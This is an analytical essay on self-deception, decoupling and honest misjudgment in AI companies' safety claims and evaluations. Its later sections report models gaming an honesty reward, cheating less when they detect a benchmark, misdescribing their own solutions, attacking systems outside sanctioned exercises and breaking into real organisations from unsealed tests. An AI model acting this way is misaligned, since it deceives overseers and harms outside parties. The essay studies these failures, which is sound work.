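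Having to persuade others seems to have a similar effect. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own false claims don't give themselves away by sweating or looking shifty. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested whether debaters come to believe their own case at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the 473 debaters answered questions about relevant facts and could win money for accurate answers. They tended to believe whatever helped their side. They also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not noticeably reduce either effect, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't remove them. More experienced debaters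 were less biased about facts but just as overconfident in their side.

The shift was about 21% of the average in laboratory studies, which suggests that laboratory studies overstate the effect. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed the main results. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two sides ended up about 7 points apart on the facts and 6 points apart in confidence. Oddly, the reanalysis also found that debaters who argued for a motion moved about 9 points towards it, while those who argued against it hardly moved. This was a robustness check on one set of debaters, so a new experiment could still produce different results.

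Two of the three economists had already run a laboratory experiment in which 288 people took an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four. The average estimate was 62.0% among the would-be persuaders and 57.8% among the rest. This difference loses statistical significance if one unusually pessimistic person is left out, but in a second experiment with 400 people the difference was larger, at 60.8% against 54.4%. In *Strategically delusional*, a separate team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), also found that people who expected to persuade others overrated themselves more, and that they searched for information in ways likely to bring them good news.

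Related research has held up less well. In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs), people argue for a view they reject and then move towards it. The largest attempt to repeat it, across many laboratories, failed. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the implications. The failure is at least a good reason to give more weight to the evidence from debaters and law students than to any single laboratory result.

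### Who pays for the trial

Medicine has much more data on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, covered 75 papers comparing industry-funded drug and device studies with others. The industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and about a third more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. An earlier edition of the review found much the same. The industry-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

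So the bias probably enters through choices those checks don't cover. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose the outcome on which the drug looks best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Some sponsors surely do this to mislead, and others may have convinced themselves that their choices are justified. The pooled results are good evidence that funding matters, but they can't distinguish deliberate bias from self-deception.

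AI companies offer the same opportunities for self-deception. Consider a safety researcher who owns shares in her employer, has a senior title there and counts her colleagues as her closest friends. She has to choose a problem to work on. Teaching a model to refuse rude requests is tractable, and her colleagues will thank her for it. Finding out whether the next model should be released could mean they lose a year's work. She can choose the first for good reasons and never notice that she always finds good reasons to choose problems that annoy nobody.

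Then she has to choose a metric. She could count how often the agent deletes files per job or per hour of work. If the new agent takes on longer jobs, it may look worse per job and better per hour. Both metrics are defensible, and if she chooses after seeing the results, she will probably be more persuaded by the argument for the one that favors the new agent. Choosing beforehand would prevent that, but she could still have picked tests that she expected to go well.

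Ambiguous results leave the most room for motivated reasoning. Suppose the agent deletes a folder during a test and its written reasoning mentions that this might be a test. She could read this as a sign that the agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or as a harmless guess about an artificial setting. If she demands three repetitions before accepting the alarming reading and none before accepting the other, she is holding the unwelcome conclusion to a higher standard, as the heavy caffeine consumers did.

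Nobody knows how often this happens. There is little direct evidence from AI research, and for 2025 and 2026 it consists mostly of people's impressions of their own or their rivals' workplaces. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which staff at AI companies and comparable outsiders judge the same ambiguous safety results. They could run a similar test without much difficulty by showing the same transcripts to employees of two companies, telling half of each group that the model is their own company's and the other half that it is a competitor's, and checking whether the verdicts change. Until someone does, the case for motivated reasoning in AI safety teams rests on extrapolating from studies of students and debaters and from drug trials. This is reasonable, but it can't show that a particular team is biased, and a gap between a company's claims and its conduct may come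 from how the company is organised.

### Optimists, critics and the truth

People at AI companies might be more optimistic about safety than outsiders because they were optimists before they joined. Spamann notes the same problem with studies of practising lawyers. Lawyers' predictions lean towards their own clients, but lawyers have some choice about which side to represent, and may choose the side they already think is right. Someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe is less likely to take a job building it. Employees who become alarmed may leave, which makes those who stay look more complacent on average even if none of them has changed their mind.

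The debating results give a rough idea of how much selection might matter. Suppose employees put the chance of a disaster at 5% on average and outside critics at 30%. If taking a side moves people about 7 points apart, as it did the debaters, it would account for a little over a quarter of that gap. Employees have years to persuade themselves, while the debaters had 15 minutes, so this may be too low. Then again, Spamann's students showed a bigger bias when they learned their role half an hour beforehand than when they had known it for five days. (Those groups came from different semesters, so something else may explain it.)

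Asking people about the risks of AI before they join a company, and again a year or two later, would help show whether they became optimistic there or already were. Asking people who turned down an offer would also help. The remedy depends on the answer. Taking away a researcher's shares won't change a view she held before she had any, but a company could still balance its optimists by letting pessimists make some of the decisions about release.

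Critics of AI companies have motives too. An advocate may depend on donors who worry about AI, or have a public reputation for warning about it. Self-deception can also lead people to beliefs they don't welcome. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a jealous husband who decides on scant evidence that his wife is having an affair. Mele's explanation is that the husband would so hate to be made a fool of that wrongly trusting her seems worse than wrongly suspecting her. Similarly, a critic who thinks that missing a real danger would be unforgivable may accept thin evidence of danger. Critics are also unlikely to notice their own bias if they resemble the bargainers who could see bias only in their opponents. Either side can therefore easily misuse claims about the other's motives.

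A motive doesn't show that a belief is false. Mele points out that biased thinking can arrive at a true belief by luck, and an employee who owns company shares may still have reasoned well. If she says that the new agent deletes fewer files than the old one, outsiders can give both agents the same jobs and count the files. Her shares are a reason to check, but they no longer matter once the files are counted. But if she says that a model nobody has built yet will stay under human control, nobody can test that today. Her listeners have to rely partly on her judgment, and they have some reason to trust it less than if she had nothing to gain. The same applies to a critic who is certain of the opposite.

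## Decoupling and organised hypocrisy in AI companies

A company can mislead its customers even if nobody in it lies or fools themselves. Suppose the company behind "our safest yet" has a rule that its safety team tests every new agent on long jobs. The team is small, so it waits for product managers to ask. The new agent's manager doesn't ask, because she assumes the safety team would have contacted her if it needed anything. A publicist looks up the rule and writes that the company tests all its agents on long jobs. The claim is false, but everyone involved had an ordinary reason to think somebody else had done the testing.

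Sociologists have studied gaps like this since the 1970s, under the name of decoupling.

### Rules that exist for outsiders

John Meyer and Brian Rowan began this line of research with *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organisations often create departments, rules and procedures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and staff. But the expected rules can interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps the rules and lets the work carry on separately. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues give the example of school principals who introduce a formal plan for better teaching but seldom visit classrooms to check whether anyone follows it.

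In Meyer and Rowan's account, such an organisation holds together because people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and avoid inspecting them too closely. This is usually a decent way to treat colleagues, but it also led both the product manager and the safety team to rely on a test that nobody ran.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations facing conflicting demands satisfy some with talk, others with decisions and others with actions. Organised hypocrisy is the resulting mismatch between talk, decisions and actions. For example, a town council might promise lower spending, vote for a savings plan and then build a swimming pool. Brunsson also thought that strong talk can make the matching action less likely, because it satisfies the people who wanted action. If he is right, an AI company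 that has just published a strict safety framework might find it easier to release a risky model than a company that has published nothing.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between an organisation's policy and what its staff do, as with the long-job tests that nobody ran. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The company might run every long-job test and still miss the deletions because its test computers hold too few files. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, means-ends decoupling has become more common because outsiders now demand transparency and treat a company that ignores its own policy as morally at fault. It is most likely where results are hard to measure, as in work on catastrophic risk, where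 nobody can count the disasters that a safety framework has prevented.

Frank Wijen took this further in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), a theoretical paper about sustainability standards. Outsiders often can't see what a farmer or logger does, or tell which practices help. People who write standards therefore favour concrete, uniform rules that inspectors can check. But the best practice varies from place to place, so a producer who follows the rules strictly can end up further from the goal than one who uses good judgment. Looser rules allow for that judgment but also make cheating easier. An AI company could face the same trade-off if a regulator required its agents to pass a fixed set of 500 long jobs. Its engineers could train the agents until they passed them all, and have less time to look for faults that those jobs don't reveal.

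A gap between a company's policies and its practices may or may not be deliberate. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), by Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. The companies were under similar pressure to behave responsibly, but their practices departed from their policies for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than managers did, managers tended to fake compliance if they thought it served their interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about how to read the situation, the companies muddled through, and the gap grew out of many uncoordinated local decisions.

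Outsiders see little of what happens inside frontier AI companies, and customers, investors and governments want different things from them. These conditions can separate policy from practice without any intent to deceive, so a gap between the two is weak evidence of faking. Asking several managers privately what the policy requires would give better evidence. If they all describe the same gap and the same reason for keeping quiet about it, the company is probably faking. If they give conflicting accounts of the policy, the gap is probably due to confusion.

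### What ethics workers and product managers say

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Four were with people in machine learning who had no such role. The study was published in 2023 and mainly describes the industry before the chatbot boom. The ethics workers found their colleagues friendly and generally willing to help, but couldn't require anyone to do anything. Product managers had launch dates to meet, and often consulted the ethics team only when a model had finished training. Companies rewarded staff for improving numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to express harm as a number. Reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

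A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been covering up the problem, or he may have sincerely trusted his company's reviews, which is the attitude Meyer and Rowan described.

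*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that some companies had by then adopted standard release reviews, documentation and reusable testing tools. The 26 interviewees had often made these routine, but the routines still changed products less than one would expect, because the ethics staff had no authority over the products. The staff got furthest when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a quality defect. The ethics process tended to leave out harms that were neither, so it worked as designed but covered only part of what the company promised in its principles. This is closer to means-ends decoupling than what Ali's interviewees described.

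Both groups of ethics workers thought product managers held the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product jobs. The managers mostly saw themselves as applying standards their superiors had set. Some at larger companies assumed another team had already dealt with responsibility. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." In the survey, 77% said uncertainty about what "responsibility" looks like was a difficulty.

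So ethics workers wait for decisions from product managers, some of whom think that specialists have already made them. These studies are good evidence that a company can neglect its principles without anyone deciding to, but weaker evidence about frontier AI companies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most tightly controlled workplaces may be missing from the sample. Smith's survey covered anyone in product work who used generative AI, including people in manufacturing and retail. Ethics staff may also remember the arguments they lost better than the ones they won.

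### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the number of companies to 16. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies met their commitments.

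In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

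OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had had the least time, came last with 13%. The average was a little over half: the paper gives both 54% and 53.3%, while the individual scores it lists average 52.5%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this and a later passage gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the highest score, which three companies received, was two points out of three.

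A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This is quite likely for security, where publishing details can help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A point is also weak evidence that a company changed what it does. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

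The scores therefore measure what companies have documented. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. Its members may do more to keep their promises, or they may be better at producing the documents that outsiders expect. Researchers would need access to the companies to find policy-practice decoupling, because they would have to compare the documents with what staff do.

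### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Outsiders can see unusually clearly how Anthropic's safety policy has changed, because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It defined levels of ability and the safeguards each required. If a model in training became too capable for the security in place, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the security was adequate.

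A footnote near the end allowed an exception. If another company reached one of these levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. The board could also change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

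Anthropic replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
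|---|---|---|
| Required security isn't ready | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards |
| Competitors do less | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its requirements | Anthropic follows its own, more modest plans |
| Protecting the most capable models from theft by states | A requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious research towards it |
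| What Anthropic publishes | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model from states in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company down as much in some other way. He didn't think either would be a good idea for Anthropic.

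*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive work or a pause.

In a reply to Karnofsky's post, one critic called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise", on which people had based career decisions. Another reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. This critic argued that a policy the company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient is not a commitment. Critics also objected to the idea that careful companies must keep up with careless ones, because a company that races as fast as its least careful competitor is no longer being careful.

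Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of its core goals. He was surprised that critics had offered so few specifics about who had promised what. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, and they thought it better to admit a limit than to keep a rule that the company wouldn't follow. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

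It is hard to call this a broken promise on the written text alone. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, it did so in public, and the critics weren't complaining that it had trained a model when the old rules required a pause. But the footnote only partly excuses the change, because its exception applied only when a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. In version 3.0 Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it removed the rule in advance, without having to show that the exception applied. What employees reportedly said in conversation also didn't include the exception. If the critics remember those conversations correctly, Anthropic's staff made promises that the company has since broken.

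Only a few details fit policy-practice decoupling. In a 2024 review still on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and using tests in one area that weren't designed to establish a safety margin the policy mentioned. It judged the risk minimal, doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, and revised the policy to account for the missing margin. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. A company that keeps adjusting its policy to its practice will never show much of a gap between them, so outsiders need to read old versions of the policy as well as the current one.

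Brunsson's organised hypocrisy better describes the years before the change. The main text gave people who worried about AI, including possible recruits, the firm limit they wanted. The company also needed to be able to keep up with its competitors, and the footnote and the power to amend allowed for that. Employees who talked about the mast may have believed what they said. Nobody had to plan the misunderstanding, though a company that gained recruits and goodwill from it had little reason to clear it up. Before 2026, at least one critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called the presentation misleading in practice, because the policy didn't strictly require pausing and Anthropic probably wouldn't pause.

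Anthropic therefore revised its policy openly in February, ending a misleading impression it had allowed to last for more than two years. The charge of safety-washing is stronger against the old policy, which many people admired, than against the new one.

The new policy has a different weakness. Anthropic now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. Wijen's paper partly supports this, since fixed rules can fail to achieve their purpose when nobody knows yet which precautions work. The drawback, which the paper also predicts and Anthropic concedes, is that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. Anthropic could publish every risk report on time, conclude in one of them that the danger is unacceptable, and still release the model because competitors would release theirs, which would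 be publicly visible means-ends decoupling. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

### When hypocrisy pulls practice upward

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that announcing an ideal can help bring it about, even if the company is still far from meeting it. Staff and critics can quote the announcement back at the company. If companies could claim only what they already did, they would make modest claims and nobody could hold them to anything better. Brunsson expected talk to sometimes replace action, so anyone defending such talk needs to show cases in which it didn't.

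Anthropic's old safety policy shaped its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, for instance to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy required the company to withstand persistent jailbreak attempts before it released a sufficiently capable model. Largely because of that requirement, researchers gave priority to classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked and make sure that partners selling the model ran them too. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, but the written goal allowed the officer responsible for the policy to ask all of them for help. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic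 wouldn't have become so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy. He is not a neutral witness, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his account somewhat more credible.

The same policy did less good where it required protection against states. Staff saw no way to achieve this in time, and the requirement gave the company a reason to doubt any evidence that a model had reached the next level. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's new list of safety goals follows this advice, though a company that picks its own goals can pick easy ones. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. Both are real steps, but they will make models harder to steal only once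 they lead to better security.

Smith and colleagues' survey provides some broader evidence. People whose employers had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices it asked about, and the same was true of policies on generative AI. The largest difference was for adversarial testing, in which staff attack their own system to find faults. The odds of reporting it were about 14 times as high where there was a policy, which is a smaller difference in probability. For example, if 3% of people without a policy reported such testing, about 31% of people with one would, or roughly ten times the share. These results fit the idea that stated ideals improve practice, but can't establish it. The same people reported both the policies and the practices, so those who think well of their employer may have overstated both. Employers that already tested their systems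 may also be the ones that write policies.

In both the jailbreak case and the interviews, someone inside the company had to invoke the ideal. The ethics workers who talked to Ahlawat and colleagues made progress when they could point to a regulation or a quality standard that a product team already accepted. A principle such as "we put safety first" helps them much less, because a manager can agree with it and still launch the product. In 2025, an Anthropic employee who thought a model in training had become too capable for the company's security could cite a sentence requiring a pause. Under version 3.0, the same employee could report that the company had strayed from its published plans or described its safeguards wrongly in a risk report, but could cite a rule requiring it to stop only if the company had a clear lead or its competitors all had strong safeguards.

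## Honest misjudgment: sincere safety work that gives false reassurance

A company can follow its own safety policy, handle its evidence fairly and still be wrong about its product. One of the "safest yet" companies tested long jobs and hired outsiders to look for faults, but its agent deleted files only when it ran alongside a type of customer software that nobody had good reason to try. This is honest misjudgment, a false belief about safety that someone formed with reasonable care and without letting their interests influence it. It can still give customers false reassurance, which is confidence in safety that the evidence does not support, whatever its cause. Customers took the company's safety claim to apply to all software, although the tests supported it only for the software they covered.

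### Useless, overrated and harmful safeguards

Suppose the company adds a warning screen that appears before its agent deletes anything. Without the screen, the agent wrongly deletes 100 files in every 1,000 jobs. Customers recover 80 of them from backups and lose 20. The engineers sincerely expect the screen to halve the deletions.

The confirmation screen may do nothing, because customers' software clicks "OK" automatically. It may help, but much less than the engineers think. Or it may prevent many deletions and still leave customers worse off, because people who feel protected make fewer backups.

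| What happens | Files wrongly deleted | Share recovered | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| The screen does nothing | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| The screen helps a little | 90 | 80% | 18 |
| The screen helps a lot, and customers relax | 60 | 50% | 30 |

Customers lose the most files with the most effective screen. With 60 wrong deletions, they are better off than before only if they recover more than two-thirds of the files. An engineer who counts deletions without checking backups will conclude that the screen is a success. Even a useless screen can do harm if customers relax, since they would lose 50 files if they recovered only half of 100 deleted ones.

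The engineers are equally honest in every row, but they should respond differently in each. They should repair or remove a screen that does nothing, and describe a slightly helpful one more modestly. If customers have become less careful, the engineers should keep the screen and remind them to back up their files.

### Tests that measure something else

A test's name describes what its designers hoped to measure, which may not be what the test measures. In early 2026 Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. One reward was for honesty, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept gaming it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic noticed this along with other signs of cheating, threw away three days of training and changed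 the tasks. Someone who looked only at the reward could have sincerely concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Tests that seem to measure the same thing can also give opposite results. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

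Both statements could be true. AISI looked at one kind of situation, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off, while OpenAI described an overall result. A model may break fewer rules in general but more when asked to hack something. But a customer who read only OpenAI's sentence would be unlikely to guess the exception. The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticised, whose scores mostly track general ability, also measure something other than what their names suggest.

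### Models that recognise tests

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model they saw suggest, unprompted, that it might be in a test, in maybe 1 or 2% of cases. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a December 2026 OpenAI statement, reports that newer OpenAI models can often detect tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

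AISI reported a related problem the same month in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI also found models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

Safety tests can give false reassurance if models behave better in them than in real use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the model cheated 7% of the time. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task,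 and peralice calls it very tentative.

Before trying the extra line, peralice had found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most tasks in a larger benchmark, and thought there was a real possibility that Anthropic had solved this sort of cheating. When the grading program flagged a few cases, peralice at first assumed the program was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. So even an outside researcher who was looking for cheating came close to giving false reassurance.

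In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations during real use. The models worked on long tasks and had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might mistake a locked folder for a test of persistence and break in, although it would have stopped if it were working for a real customer.

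The two results may be compatible, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the test was for. Together, they show that a tester can't assume every result makes the model look better than it is and subtract a few points to correct for it, because some results make it look worse.

### Faults that testers miss

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, passing may only mean that the testers failed to find a problem. Suppose an agent completes 300 test jobs without wrongly deleting a file. An agent that wrongly deletes a file in one job out of 100 would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a fault rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 wrongful deletions in a million customer jobs. This calculation also assumes that customers' jobs resemble the test jobs, which was the careful company's mistake.

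Testers can miss a fault in one safeguard because another safeguard hides its effects. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also screens its conversations with classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every version with the full safeguards refused all the requests in one benchmark, but an early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused. If SecureBio had tested only versions with the full safeguards, it would have recorded a perfect score and not known that the model's own refusals were largely missing. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a corrected version before the release.

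### The tests that were connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic failed to check a crucial safeguard in some tests of its models' hacking skills. It believed that the tests ran on computers cut off from the internet, but the computers were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, knew this, because of a misunderstanding between them. In each test, a model was told that it had no internet access and had to break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Some of the models found real organisations' systems and broke into them.

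The error came to light because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records for anything similar. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

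That search was incomplete. While gathering records in August for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a batch of connected tests it had overlooked, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. For at least six months, it had been wrong to believe that the tests were sealed.

This example shows how people can become less careful when they trust a safeguard. Anthropic switches off its usual filters in such tests to learn what the model can do without them, and it considered this safe as long as the tests were sealed. It later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It had to switch the filters off, but it could have monitored the tests as they ran or checked beforehand that they were sealed. Both precautions would have seemed less urgent to anyone who was sure the tests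 were sealed.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone knew about the open connection or wanted it. The account is the company's own, though METR has agreed to investigate. It is more doubtful that the company took reasonable care. It was essential that the tests be sealed, and Anthropic accepts that careful checks beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. The company sincerely believed the tests were sealed, but the case falls somewhat short of honest misjudgment as defined here.

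### Judging safety research in advance

A researcher choosing which safety problem to work on has to guess what will turn out to matter, perhaps years ahead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models make such choices.

In one study, a model wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

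Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' favourite in 60% of them, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. There are too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the results so far give no sign that AI companies can hand this kind of judgment to their models.

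The 77% probably overstates how good the experts are at this. Baig and colleagues deliberately selected pairs on which people were likely to agree, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones reduce risk, so the experts could agree and still be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels also come from reviewers' opinions.

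A researcher who spends two years on a technique that turns out to be useless may have chosen as well as anyone could have. Failure by itself is weak evidence of bad faith or even carelessness. Critics who say the project was obviously hopeless should be able to point to someone who said so, with reasons, before it started.

### Limits, predictions and corrections

Safety researchers can't avoid all mistakes, but they can make their mistakes easier to find, for example by stating what a test can't show. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to say which claim they tested and to share their evidence that the result is valid, such as how they checked whether the model had exploited a shortcut. AISI presents its counts of models' attempts to cheat as lower bounds because its monitoring program may have missed some.

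However, caveats can become routine. A company that prints the same page of them in every report is behaving somewhat like Mythos Preview with its honesty reward. A general caveat such as "No test is perfect" helps no one, but a specific one such as "We did not test long jobs with accounting software" helps an accountant decide whether to buy the agent.

Predictions are harder to turn into a ritual, because they can fail. The "safest yet" company could predict that customers will report fewer than five wrong deletions per 1,000 jobs in the first three months, and promise to publish the number whatever it turns out to be. OpenAI has tried something similar with its own methods. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares estimates of how often models misbehave with the rates in real use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot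 with OpenAI* describes how OpenAI agreed in November to let staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

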